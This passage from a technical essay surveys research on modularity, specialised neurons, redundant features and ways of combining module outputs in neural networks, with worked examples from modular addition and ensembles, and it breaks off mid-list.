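Bullinaria found that modules often do not help a network learn, so training or evolution may not use them even when the wiring allows it. Separate neurons prevent two tasks from interfering, but sharing neurons gives the network more connections to use for each task. The better design depends on which effect is larger.

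On the "what" and "where" tasks, modules were best only when networks were trained with squared error. Bullinaria attributed this to squared error's vanishing slope and tested the explanation by adding a small constant to the part of the slope that vanishes. With this change, the networks evolved to share every neuron instead of being fully modular, and they learned almost as fast as those trained with cross-entropy. When he let the error measure evolve as a mixture of squared error and cross-entropy, it became almost pure cross-entropy, and the networks again shared every neuron.

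He also forced networks to use the opposite architecture from the one that had evolved. They learned more slowly in every case, but the error measure mattered more than the architecture. Networks trained with cross-entropy learned faster than those trained with ordinary squared error, even when they had the wrong architecture.

The number of neurons made no difference to which design won. Sharing remained best for "what" and "where" from 9 hidden neurons, the minimum for the task, up to 1,000. Limiting the connections did favour modules, and a simple count shows why the switch was complete once half of the connections were gone. Each task has nine outputs, so a hidden neuron that serves both needs 18 outgoing connections and a neuron that serves one needs nine. If a share s of the hidden neurons serves both tasks, the fraction of possible connections in use is

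f = (1 + s)/2, and so s = 2f − 1

With 75% of the connections, half of the neurons can serve both tasks, and with 50% none can. This matches the almost straight line in Bullinaria's results. Evolution reduced the number of shared neurons, although it could have kept them and removed some of their connections at random.

Learning slowed as Bullinaria removed connections, so for these tasks modules were the best use of limited wiring but no improvement on plentiful wiring. In the classification pair for which modules were best even with full wiring, both tasks sorted points into two classes. In another pair, one task had three classes, and sharing was best with full wiring. He lists the tasks' overlap, their relative difficulty and the complexity of the class boundaries among the factors that matter.

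Bullinaria's result on the number of neurons seems to conflict with Béna and Goodman's finding that small halves specialise, but the two studies measured different things. Bullinaria recorded which outputs each neuron connected to in the networks that learned fastest, while Béna and Goodman measured what information each half carried.

### Specialised neurons in dense language models

Functions can also separate in networks whose designers imposed no such division. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, examined six dense language models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each domain relies mainly on a different network of brain regions.

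Each task consists of pairs of prompts that are nearly identical but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table", for example, should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues gave every neuron a score for each task:

score = (z_original − z_alternative) · ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation, and L measures how strongly the model favors the original prompt's answer over the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's answer is sensitive to that activation. From the neurons with positive scores, the researchers kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

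Overlap was measured as the number of top neurons two tasks had in common, divided by the number in at least one of their sets. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. The domains have distinct groups of neurons, but even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ from task to task.

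To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model performed another task. The replacement activations came from an alternative prompt with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
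|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The pattern is clear in the other domains, but the size of the losses depends heavily on the type of ablation. Substituting activations from the alternative prompt removes evidence and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one 32-billion-weight model, doing this to formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when the same neurons were set to their average activations and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9 points with the alternative prompt's activations, 1.8 with averages and 3.7 with zeros.

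These smaller losses show that the top neurons influence the answer, but that the model keeps most of its ability without them. The top neurons may be redundant because other neurons perform the same function, or many weaker neurons may each contribute a little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The separation is sharpest among the few most important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The gap has to narrow somewhat as the sets get larger, but the ablations showed the same trend. In the 32-billion-weight model, disrupting the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, so the larger sets contain many neurons that several domains use.

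Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which alone could make their neurons overlap. To check this, the researchers applied the scoring method to GPT-2 small, an early language model that does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. They found only a division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and may also represent the words' meanings less well.

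Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation protects the domains from interfering with each other, the same argument Di Ferdinando and colleagues made for "what" and "where", but Han and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results suggest that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy, since the training loss does not penalise the number of active neurons.

### Separate functions in mixed neurons

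A search for specialised neurons can miss functions that are separate but spread across the same neurons. In the earlier example of mixing, two neurons hold the scaled sum and difference of the signals x₁ and x₂, so disabling either neuron damages both signals. But subtracting only the x₁ component from the pair's combined activity removes x₁ and leaves x₂ intact.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in three ways. The strictest method assigns each whole neuron to a group. The second rotates the activity, as in the example with two neurons. The most flexible uses a linear map that can also stretch and skew the activity. Each method divides the activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. To ablate a part, they set it to zero at every time step, converted the result back into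 neuron activity and let the network continue.

The experiment tested for a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries for when disabling one part harms task A but spares task B, while disabling another part does the reverse. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. If the intended losses were 0.5 and 0.4 and the unintended ones 0.1 and 0.05, the index would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

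One study trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output keeps rising with their input, and others used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at both ends.

| Parts made from | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
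|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated activity | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks have no modules when judged by whole neurons, but the other methods show a clear separation. In another experiment, ten tanh networks received motion and colour signals together and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Neither grouping neurons nor rotating the activity separated the two, but the general linear map did. Removing the 15-dimensional motion part it found cut motion accuracy by about 39% and colour accuracy by less than 4%. The intact networks were about 87% accurate on a two-way choice, so motion accuracy fell roughly to chance. Removing the colour part reduced colour accuracy far more than motion accuracy.

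A sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. In this comparison, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The method also did not separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. For these tasks, the index never exceeded about 0.05, even at the most favourable settings.

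Double dissociations can also mislead. Bullinaria notes that weak ones can arise in fully mixed networks if two tasks depend to different degrees on the same resource, while strong ones seem to require some kind of modularity. Losses of 39% on one task and under 4% on the other, in each direction, are hard to explain by different degrees of dependence on a shared resource.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues applied the method to image models and small language models, looking for parts that separate content from style and grammar from meaning. They used retrieval to test whether images or sentences that were close together in one part shared the corresponding property. In one image model, neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share a style as neighbours in the content part, but only 1.1 times as likely when the parts had to consist of whole neurons.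 These tests show that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately. In the motion experiment, for example, an older method found a single direction in the activity that predicted the motion signal well, yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in language models, while Saha and colleagues found grammar and meaning mixed within neurons. These results are compatible because Han and colleagues put grammar and word meaning in the same domain. Broad domains may have their own neurons, while finer distinctions within a domain are spread across many neurons. The studies also looked at different parts of the models. Han and colleagues scored neurons inside each layer, where each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, and Saha and colleagues analysed the layers' outputs.

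### What a wiring diagram can show

If a diagram of a network's connections shows no path from one part to another, the second part cannot use anything the first computes. A path with very few connections also limits how much the second part can use, which explains why the two halves of Béna and Goodman's network did specialise when there were almost no connections between them.

When a network has more connections, its wiring diagram does not determine the functions of its parts. The softplus and tanh networks had the same number of neurons, the same unrestricted wiring and the same 11 tasks, but only one type developed neurons for particular tasks. This happened because the two types of neurons respond differently to input, which a wiring diagram does not show.

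Specialisation can even change over time within a single trained network. Béna and Goodman measured it at each time step and found that, with many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. When the two digits appeared at different times, a half whose own digit had not yet appeared began to represent the other one, then switched when its own appeared. Béna and Goodman therefore warn neuroscientists against inferring what brain regions do from a map of their connections.

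Separately wired halves of a network can still learn the same skill. When both halves received both images and had plenty of neurons, they specialised little, since each was large enough to recognise both digits. The wiring diagram of such a network could be identical to that of a network whose halves each recognise a different digit.

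## Why does one network learn several ways to solve the same task?

For the 2023 essay that describes the snout and ear detectors, two researchers built a data set in which each image contains two cues to the same answer. They made random black-and-white patterns on a 6 × 6 grid and gave each pattern a random label from 0 to 9. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a handwritten digit from MNIST and a pattern with the same label. A small image classifier trained only on these mixtures was about 95% accurate on them. It also scored above 50% on both digits alone and patterns alone, where guessing gives 10%, so it had learned something about both cues.

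The essay suggests that networks learn extra rules as long as these are about as easy to learn as the first. This is puzzling if training finds the simplest rule that fits the data, because a second rule makes the network more complicated. Small networks read MNIST digits with about 98% accuracy, so a rule based on the digit would have been enough.

The scores do not show how far the two rules overlap. The network might have learned the digit for five of the labels and the pattern for the other five. Given only digits or only patterns, it would then get five labels right and guess among the other five, scoring about 60%. Such a network uses both cues but has no redundancy, because it has only one mechanism for each label. Alternatively, it might have a weak digit rule and a weak pattern rule for every label. Measuring accuracy separately for each label would distinguish the two cases. The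 scores may also understate what the network learned, because a pure digit looks different from the mixtures it trained on.

### How two cues can grow together

A simplified calculation shows why similar difficulty could matter so much. Suppose every image contains two cues, and each cue reaches the output through its own chain of two connections, with all weights starting at 0.01. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of the cue, the other weight in the chain and the error that remains. Both chains therefore grow like compound interest, and the stronger cue has the higher rate. A cue of strength s adds this much to the correct logit:

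contribution = s · 0.01² · e^(2sτ)

τ is the error signal summed over training so far. The table shows how much a second cue contributes by the time a first cue of strength 1 contributes 5.

| Strength of the second cue | Its contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |

When a network chooses between two answers, a logit lead of 5 gives the correct one a probability above 99%, which leaves almost no error to train the second cue further. A cue 5% weaker than the first still ends up with more than half of the first cue's influence, while a cue half as strong ends up with practically none. In real networks, how hard a cue is to learn depends on more than its strength, but experiments have produced both outcomes.

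### Several views of the same object

An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, usually performs better than any one of them, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that this is because most images contain several features, or "views", each of which is enough to identify the object. A car is recognisable from its headlights, wheels or windows, though a photograph from the front may hide the wheels.

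Allen-Zhu and Li describe a thought experiment with two classes that have two features each. In 80% of images both features of the correct class are present, in 10% only the first, and in 10% only the second. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the images. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them from their random noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones. The starting weights determine which feature it learns, with even odds, so an ensemble will probably cover both. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network with many classes.

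They also tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Ten copies of a standard image network, trained separately, averaged 71.7% accuracy individually and reached 76.9% as an ensemble. When the researchers trained the ten as a single large network, adding up their outputs from the start, accuracy was 68.9%. The large network had room for every feature the separate networks found. On this theory, it did not learn them all because the first features it learned removed the error that would have trained the rest.

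A single network can learn more features if the training target changes. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new network to match the ensemble's probabilities instead of the plain labels, a method called distillation, and it reached 73.7%. If a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability. To reproduce that probability, the new network has to detect a cat feature it might otherwise never have learned.

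The theory explains variety between networks better than variety within one. It predicts that a network learns only one of two equally good features for each class, or a subset when there are more features. But this selection happens separately for each class, so a network trained on the mixed images could well learn digits for some labels and patterns for others.

### When an easy cue shuts out a harder one

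If one cue is much easier than the other, every network may learn the same one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. A cue that needs only one piece is simpler than a cue that puts the classes in five alternating bands and needs four.

Their closest counterpart to the digit-and-pattern images placed an MNIST digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images, so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits left all four types of network they tried unable to tell the classes apart, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet one of these types reached 95.4% when it trained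 on the photographs alone, so it could have learned to use them.

Networks can rely on an easy cue even when it is less reliable than the alternatives. In another data set, Shah and colleagues combined a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy with many banded cues that were each always right. The networks relied entirely on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. With the simple cue removed, they learned the banded ones and reached 100%. Ensembles did not help, because networks with different random starts all relied on the same cue. In the multi-view case, by contrast, a new random start often leads a network to learn a new feature.

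These data sets were built to make the bias visible, and real photographs seem to show a milder form of it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on two standard photograph collections depend on only a few directions in their input. When they trained further networks on the features that earlier ones had not used, the combined model withstood random noise much better, so those features were worth learning.

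The mechanism behind this is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. The network learns the common feature first, which reduces its error and leaves too little gradient for the rarer feature to develop properly.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. For two features and two classes, and with a simplified model of a wide network, the paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy when the features differ in strength and occur in the same examples. If they have equal strength, or no examples in common, the equations for the two features can be solved separately.

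The effect can depend on a very small change in the data. In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden neurons used both coordinates to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the use of the other coordinate, but replacing the L2 penalty on the weights with one on the logits did. The logit penalty keeps the strong feature from driving the logits so high that the error disappears, which leaves some gradient for the weaker feature.

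Whether a network learns a second cue therefore depends mainly on how much error remains while that cue is still developing. Two cues of similar strength and frequency can both develop before the error is gone. Two unequal cues can also both develop if the easier one leaves many mistakes, which probably explains why breed classifiers have both snout and ear detectors. A few mistakes are not enough, because the network can memorise those training examples instead of learning another cue, as happened in both the thought experiment and the experiment with the 95% cue.

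### Equally good rules in modular addition

Several equally hard rules solve modular addition, so there is no simplest one for the network to learn. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2.

One way to solve it is to place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and each possible answer c can receive the score

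cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The right answer scores 1. If p is prime, every other answer scores lower, so a single frequency is enough in principle. But the margin is tiny. With p = 59, the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, and trained networks usually add up the scores from several frequencies.

Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, which leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. For a prime p, multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any of these frequencies into any other without changing the addition task, so none of them is simpler or more common in the data than the rest.

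In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. They traced this to the starting weights. Each neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all the frequencies, just as any sound is a mixture of pure tones, and these frequencies compete within the neuron.

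Three quantities describe each frequency in a neuron. Its strength in the incoming weights is α, its strength in the outgoing weights is β, and D is the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. Early in training they change at these rates:

dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D
dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D
dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

No frequency appears in another's equations, so at this stage they grow independently. Growth is fastest when the mismatch is small, and it speeds up as the strengths increase. In the simplest case, with D = 0 and α = √2 · β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency then starts 10% stronger than another, it grows a hundredfold in the time the weaker one grows tenfold. A small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron, and He and colleagues compare the starting weights to lottery tickets.

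The neurons also develop independently at first. All the weights are small, so the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the training signal that reaches one neuron hardly depends on what the others are doing. Each neuron therefore settles on a frequency at random, independently of the others. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average, so it is very unlikely that any would be missing. Neurons learning one frequency don't yet weaken the training signal for the others, because no frequency has reduced the error at this stage.

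The equations assume small starting weights and neurons that square their input, but the main experiment's network used ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. To justify the simplification, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring in the trained network, and its accuracy stayed at 100%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks cover all the frequencies when they have one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own code for the numbers, reduces the count, typically to between three and seven in earlier studies. This smaller count grows only with the logarithm of p, and McCracken and colleagues prove that this many frequencies are enough to give the right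 answer a clear lead over the wrong ones. They do not know what causes the drop. One possibility is that all the neurons share a learned code, so frequencies have to compete across the whole network and not just within each neuron.

### A quick solution and a slow one

One network can also develop two solutions at different times. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new examples. After much more training, its accuracy on them jumps.

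In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to label strings of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network was not told. The network first learned the 1,000 training strings while performing at chance on new ones, and later labeled both perfectly.

To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. A large part of the network was necessary before the jump, but only six or eight neurons were necessary afterwards. These neurons had not stood out until shortly before the jump, when their weights grew rapidly while most of the others shrank. The answers from the rest of the network, tested without them, then matched the full network's answers less and less.

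Both solutions fit the training data, but only the sparse one gives correct answers on new strings. The sparse neurons did little while the dense solution determined the network's output, and the dense solution faded once the sparse neurons determined it instead, so the two are not a lasting redundant pair. Merrill and colleagues call this competition and attribute the change to the growth of the sparse neurons' weights. They observed the growth and the change happening together but did not test whether one caused the other, for example by holding those weights fixed.

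Their result is also evidence against the idea that training finds the simplest rule. One design uses eight neurons, one for each combination of the three hidden numbers, and a more compact design uses six. A four-neuron design also exists, but none of the five training runs found it.

The early solution is not pure memorisation either. In another experiment on modular addition, accuracy on new pairs, before it jumped, matched the share of those pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result in the training data. He and colleagues also found more than memorisation in their grokking experiment. Several frequencies grew in each neuron during the memorisation phase, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, later removed the weaker ones.

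### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that use the same circle and the same frequency may still combine the two numbers, a and b, in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two algorithms. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from a by values from b. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and finds which slice of the disc it falls in. This requires only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily.

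The Pizza's logit for an answer c has an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A single circle therefore works poorly for such pairs. In one Pizza network with p = 59, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%. Circles with different frequencies fail on different pairs, so they largely make up for each other's failures. This helps explain why the network keeps several circles, without relying on luck in the starting weights.

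The same network had three weaker circles that helped with inputs the main circles handled poorly. They reached only 16.7% accuracy by themselves and had little influence on the answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles formed early in training to correct the main circles' mistakes and that weight decay later made them mostly irrelevant.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The researchers varied how much a transformer could use attention, from none to the normal amount. Networks with little attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, and those with more tended to learn the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to favour the Clock. Some networks may have used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, so there are other solutions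 besides these two.

McCracken and colleagues later argued that the two are versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a sum from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups have in common.

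*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared 703 trained networks of each architecture. In the supposed Clock networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza, whereas a true Clock would have produced a circle. So did the inputs in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. The equations of He and colleagues also suggest this, since they contain a squared version of the Pizza's extra factor.

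The case for a shared representation is strong, but the networks differ in their outputs. Zhong and colleagues found that the correct logit depended heavily on a − b in their Pizza network and much less in their Clock network. The same first-layer signals could lead to different logits. So the number of ways a network solves the task depends on the level of description. A network with five frequencies has five circuits, which may all be copies of one algorithm.

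### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

A demanding task might rule out most of the alternative solutions. Huang and Rajan (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* by training 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks that involved memory, decisions, rhythms and tracking a position. They made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, longer delays or extra goals, and compared 50 networks with different random starts in each condition.

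On harder tasks, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways, and the networks behaved more alike on sequences twice as long as those in training. Yet their weights differed more, even after the researchers matched neurons across networks to account for differences in order. A harder task seems to leave fewer workable computations but many sets of weights that carry them out. But similar activity does not guarantee similar behaviour. When the researchers changed a training setting so that the networks' internal features changed more during training, activity became more alike while behaviour on the longer sequences became more varied.

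Wider networks were more alike in activity, behaviour and weights, and so were networks trained with an L1 penalty. But similarity between networks does not show how many mechanisms each one contains. Two wide networks can be alike because both have learned every available solution. In modular addition with 512 neurons, for example, each run ends with all 11 frequencies the task allows, so the runs look alike.

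## How are the outputs of several modules combined into one decision?

A network with several circles for modular addition, or with both a snout and an ear detector, still gives only one answer. The rule that combines the outputs determines how much each mechanism counts and what happens when one of them fails. In most networks the last layer adds the outputs, multiplying each neuron's activation by a weight and summing the results to get each logit.

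### Four combination rules

Suppose each of M modules gives every possible answer c a logit zₘ(c), which softmax turns into a probability Pₘ(c).

*Adding logits* gives each answer the total Σ zₘ(c). Since e raised to a sum is a product of exponentials, this is the same as multiplying the modules' probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1:

P(c) = P₁(c) · P₂(c) · … · P_M(c) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same product over all the answers. Geoffrey Hinton introduced this as the "product of experts" in 1999.

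Averaging scores each answer c by the mean of the probabilities that the M modules assign to it, (1/M) Σ Pₘ(c). Majority voting is a cruder version that counts only each module's first choice.

When *the most confident module decides*, the network takes its answer from whichever module gives its first choice the highest probability. Béna and Goodman used a rule of this kind to choose between the competing halves of their network.

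*Learned weighting* scores each answer c as Σ gₘ(x) · Pₘ(c), where Pₘ(c) is the probability module m assigns to c, and the weights gₘ(x) are learned and add up to 1. The weights can depend on the input x, as in the 1991 gating network and the routers of mixture-of-experts models.

These rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the only breeds are "beagle" and "pug", and a snout module and an ear module each give "beagle" a probability of 80%, while a tail module gives it 2%. The weights in the last row are invented.

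| Rule | Result for "beagle" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Add logits | 25% | Pug |
| Average probabilities | 54% | Beagle |
| Majority vote | 2 votes to 1 | Beagle |
| Most confident module decides | 2% | Pug |
| Learned weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 33% | Pug |

Adding logits favours "pug" because near-certainty produces a very large logit. The snout and ear modules each add 1.4 to the lead of "beagle", but the tail module subtracts 3.9. If the tail module gave "beagle" a probability of zero, no amount of evidence from the other modules could make up for it. When probabilities are averaged instead, each of the three modules can change the result by at most a third.

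Adding logits therefore works well when small probabilities are accurate and badly when they are not. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, compared several rules experimentally and found that the sum rule did best, although its derivation needed the most restrictive assumptions. This rule adds probabilities, so it corresponds to averaging, not adding logits. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that with two answers and two modules, both methods choose the same answer. If the modules give the first answer probabilities p and q, the product rule, which corresponds to adding logits, chooses it when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q). This simplifies to p + q > 1, the condition for averaging.

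*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the members. The size of the gain depends on which label is correct. In the example, averaging lowers the loss from 1.45 to 0.62 if the dog is a beagle, and from 1.08 to 0.78 if it is a pug.

Adding logits is justified when the modules use separate evidence. Suppose one module responds to a dog's snout and another to its ears, and each gives "beagle" a probability of 88%, or a logit lead of 2. If the breeds are equally common, and snout and ears vary independently within each breed, then adding the logits gives the correct combined probability, 98%. If both modules respond to the same snout, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 88%. Training the network as a whole can correct this double counting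 by shrinking both modules' logits. Removing one of the two modules would then leave the network's choice unchanged but lower its confidence.

### Why overlapping errors matter

Combining modules helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose M modules each estimate a number, their errors have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

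Adding modules shrinks the second term but not the first. With independent errors (ρ = 0), three modules cut the variance to a third of its original value. With ρ = 0.5, they cut it only to two thirds, and no number of modules can bring it below half. With ρ = 0.9, three modules leave 93% of the variance, so the second and third are almost redundant.

The same holds for votes. If three voters are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

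0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Suppose three modules vote and each is right 80% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time. If no two are ever wrong on the same question, the majority is always right, which is better than when their mistakes are independent. In the worst case, whenever one module is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. The accuracy of each module is therefore not enough to determine the accuracy of the combination.

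### Three frequencies for modular addition

Modular addition shows the benefit of combining modules exactly. The score for an answer c, summed over the frequencies k that a network uses, is

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

With p = 59 and a single frequency, the right answer scores only about 0.006 higher than the next-best answer. The next table shows the sum of the scores for frequencies 1, 5 and 25.

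| Answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Off by 1 | 0.994 | 0.862 | −0.887 | 0.969 |
| Off by 7 | 0.735 | −0.833 | 0.977 | 0.879 |
| Off by 12 | 0.289 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 2.145 |

Each frequency has different near misses. An answer that is off by 1 scores almost as well as the right answer on the first circle but much worse on the third. Only the right answer scores highest on every circle. Its lead over the next-best answer overall, which is off by 12, is now 0.855, about 150 times as large as the lead with one frequency.

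Dropping any one frequency removes most of this lead, which falls to 0.144 without frequency 1 or 25 and to 0.288 without frequency 5. The lead stays above zero in each case, so in exact arithmetic any one of the three is redundant.

The size of the lead matters once the scores contain errors. If each total has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the full lead of 0.855 is about six times the typical error in the difference between two scores, so mistakes are very rare. With a lead of 0.144, the right answer beats a given nearest rival only about 85% of the time, and with a lead of 0.006 it does barely better than chance. Three mechanisms that are redundant in a precise network can therefore be complementary in a noisy one.

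A network could make up for a small lead by using larger weights. To put the right answer 5 logits ahead of the next-highest answer, it would need to multiply a single frequency's scores by about 880, but the total from three frequencies by only about 6. Any penalty on weights therefore discourages relying on a single frequency.

### Removing one of three modules

Liu and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 59, using their penalty on long connections, and it had three parallel modules. The codes for the 59 numbers formed circles in modules A and B and a three-dimensional bow tie in module C. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C.

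Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting for error correction. They add that networks with other random starts usually had an odd number of modules, which would avoid ties in a vote. But the ablation results do not fit a literal majority vote. If every module cast one vote, and at least two of the three votes were always right, at least one of the two votes left after any removal would be right. Breaking ties at random would then give an accuracy of at least 50%, and all three measured accuracies are well below that. Adding graded scores, as in the table of frequencies, explains the results better. With graded scores, there is also no need for an odd number of modules, because the sums almost never tie.

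The network's three modules are complementary. Even the best pair fails on about 66% of the sums, so no module is sufficient alone in any practical sense. The 2023 essay about snout and ear detectors instead describes the modules as redundant generalisations that each solve the classification problem independently and then vote. On this view, disabling one would leave a network that follows the rules of the others, but the measured drops don't support this.

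The essay may still be right that the modules are independent, because each has its own path through most of the network and could compute its scores without the others. The remaining pairs do far better than guessing, which would give 1.7%, so they carry much of the evidence. The ideal scores always pick the right answer, so the gap between them and these results must come from imperfections in the modules. One likely source is the Pizza's extra factor, which makes a circle nearly useless when a and b lie on opposite sides of it. For those values of a and b, a network with three circles has only two useful ones even before an ablation.

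### How hundreds of neurons cancel their noise

He and colleagues also describe their network for modular addition as a majority vote, with single neurons as the voters. For neurons that square their input, they calculated what one neuron with frequency k adds to the logit of answer c. Up to a constant, it is

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × [cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 2 cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a + b + c)/p + 4φ)]

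The phase φ sets where on the circle the neuron's wave peaks. Only the first term in the brackets is useful, because it is highest at the right answer. The second term can be twice as large and peaks at an answer that does not depend on a or b, so a single neuron is unreliable. But the two unwanted terms depend on φ and the useful one does not, so if many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases, the unwanted terms cancel and the useful ones add up.

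He and colleagues prove what remains when the cancellation is perfect. Besides squaring neurons, the proof needs four conditions:

- Each neuron's outgoing wave has twice the phase of its incoming wave.
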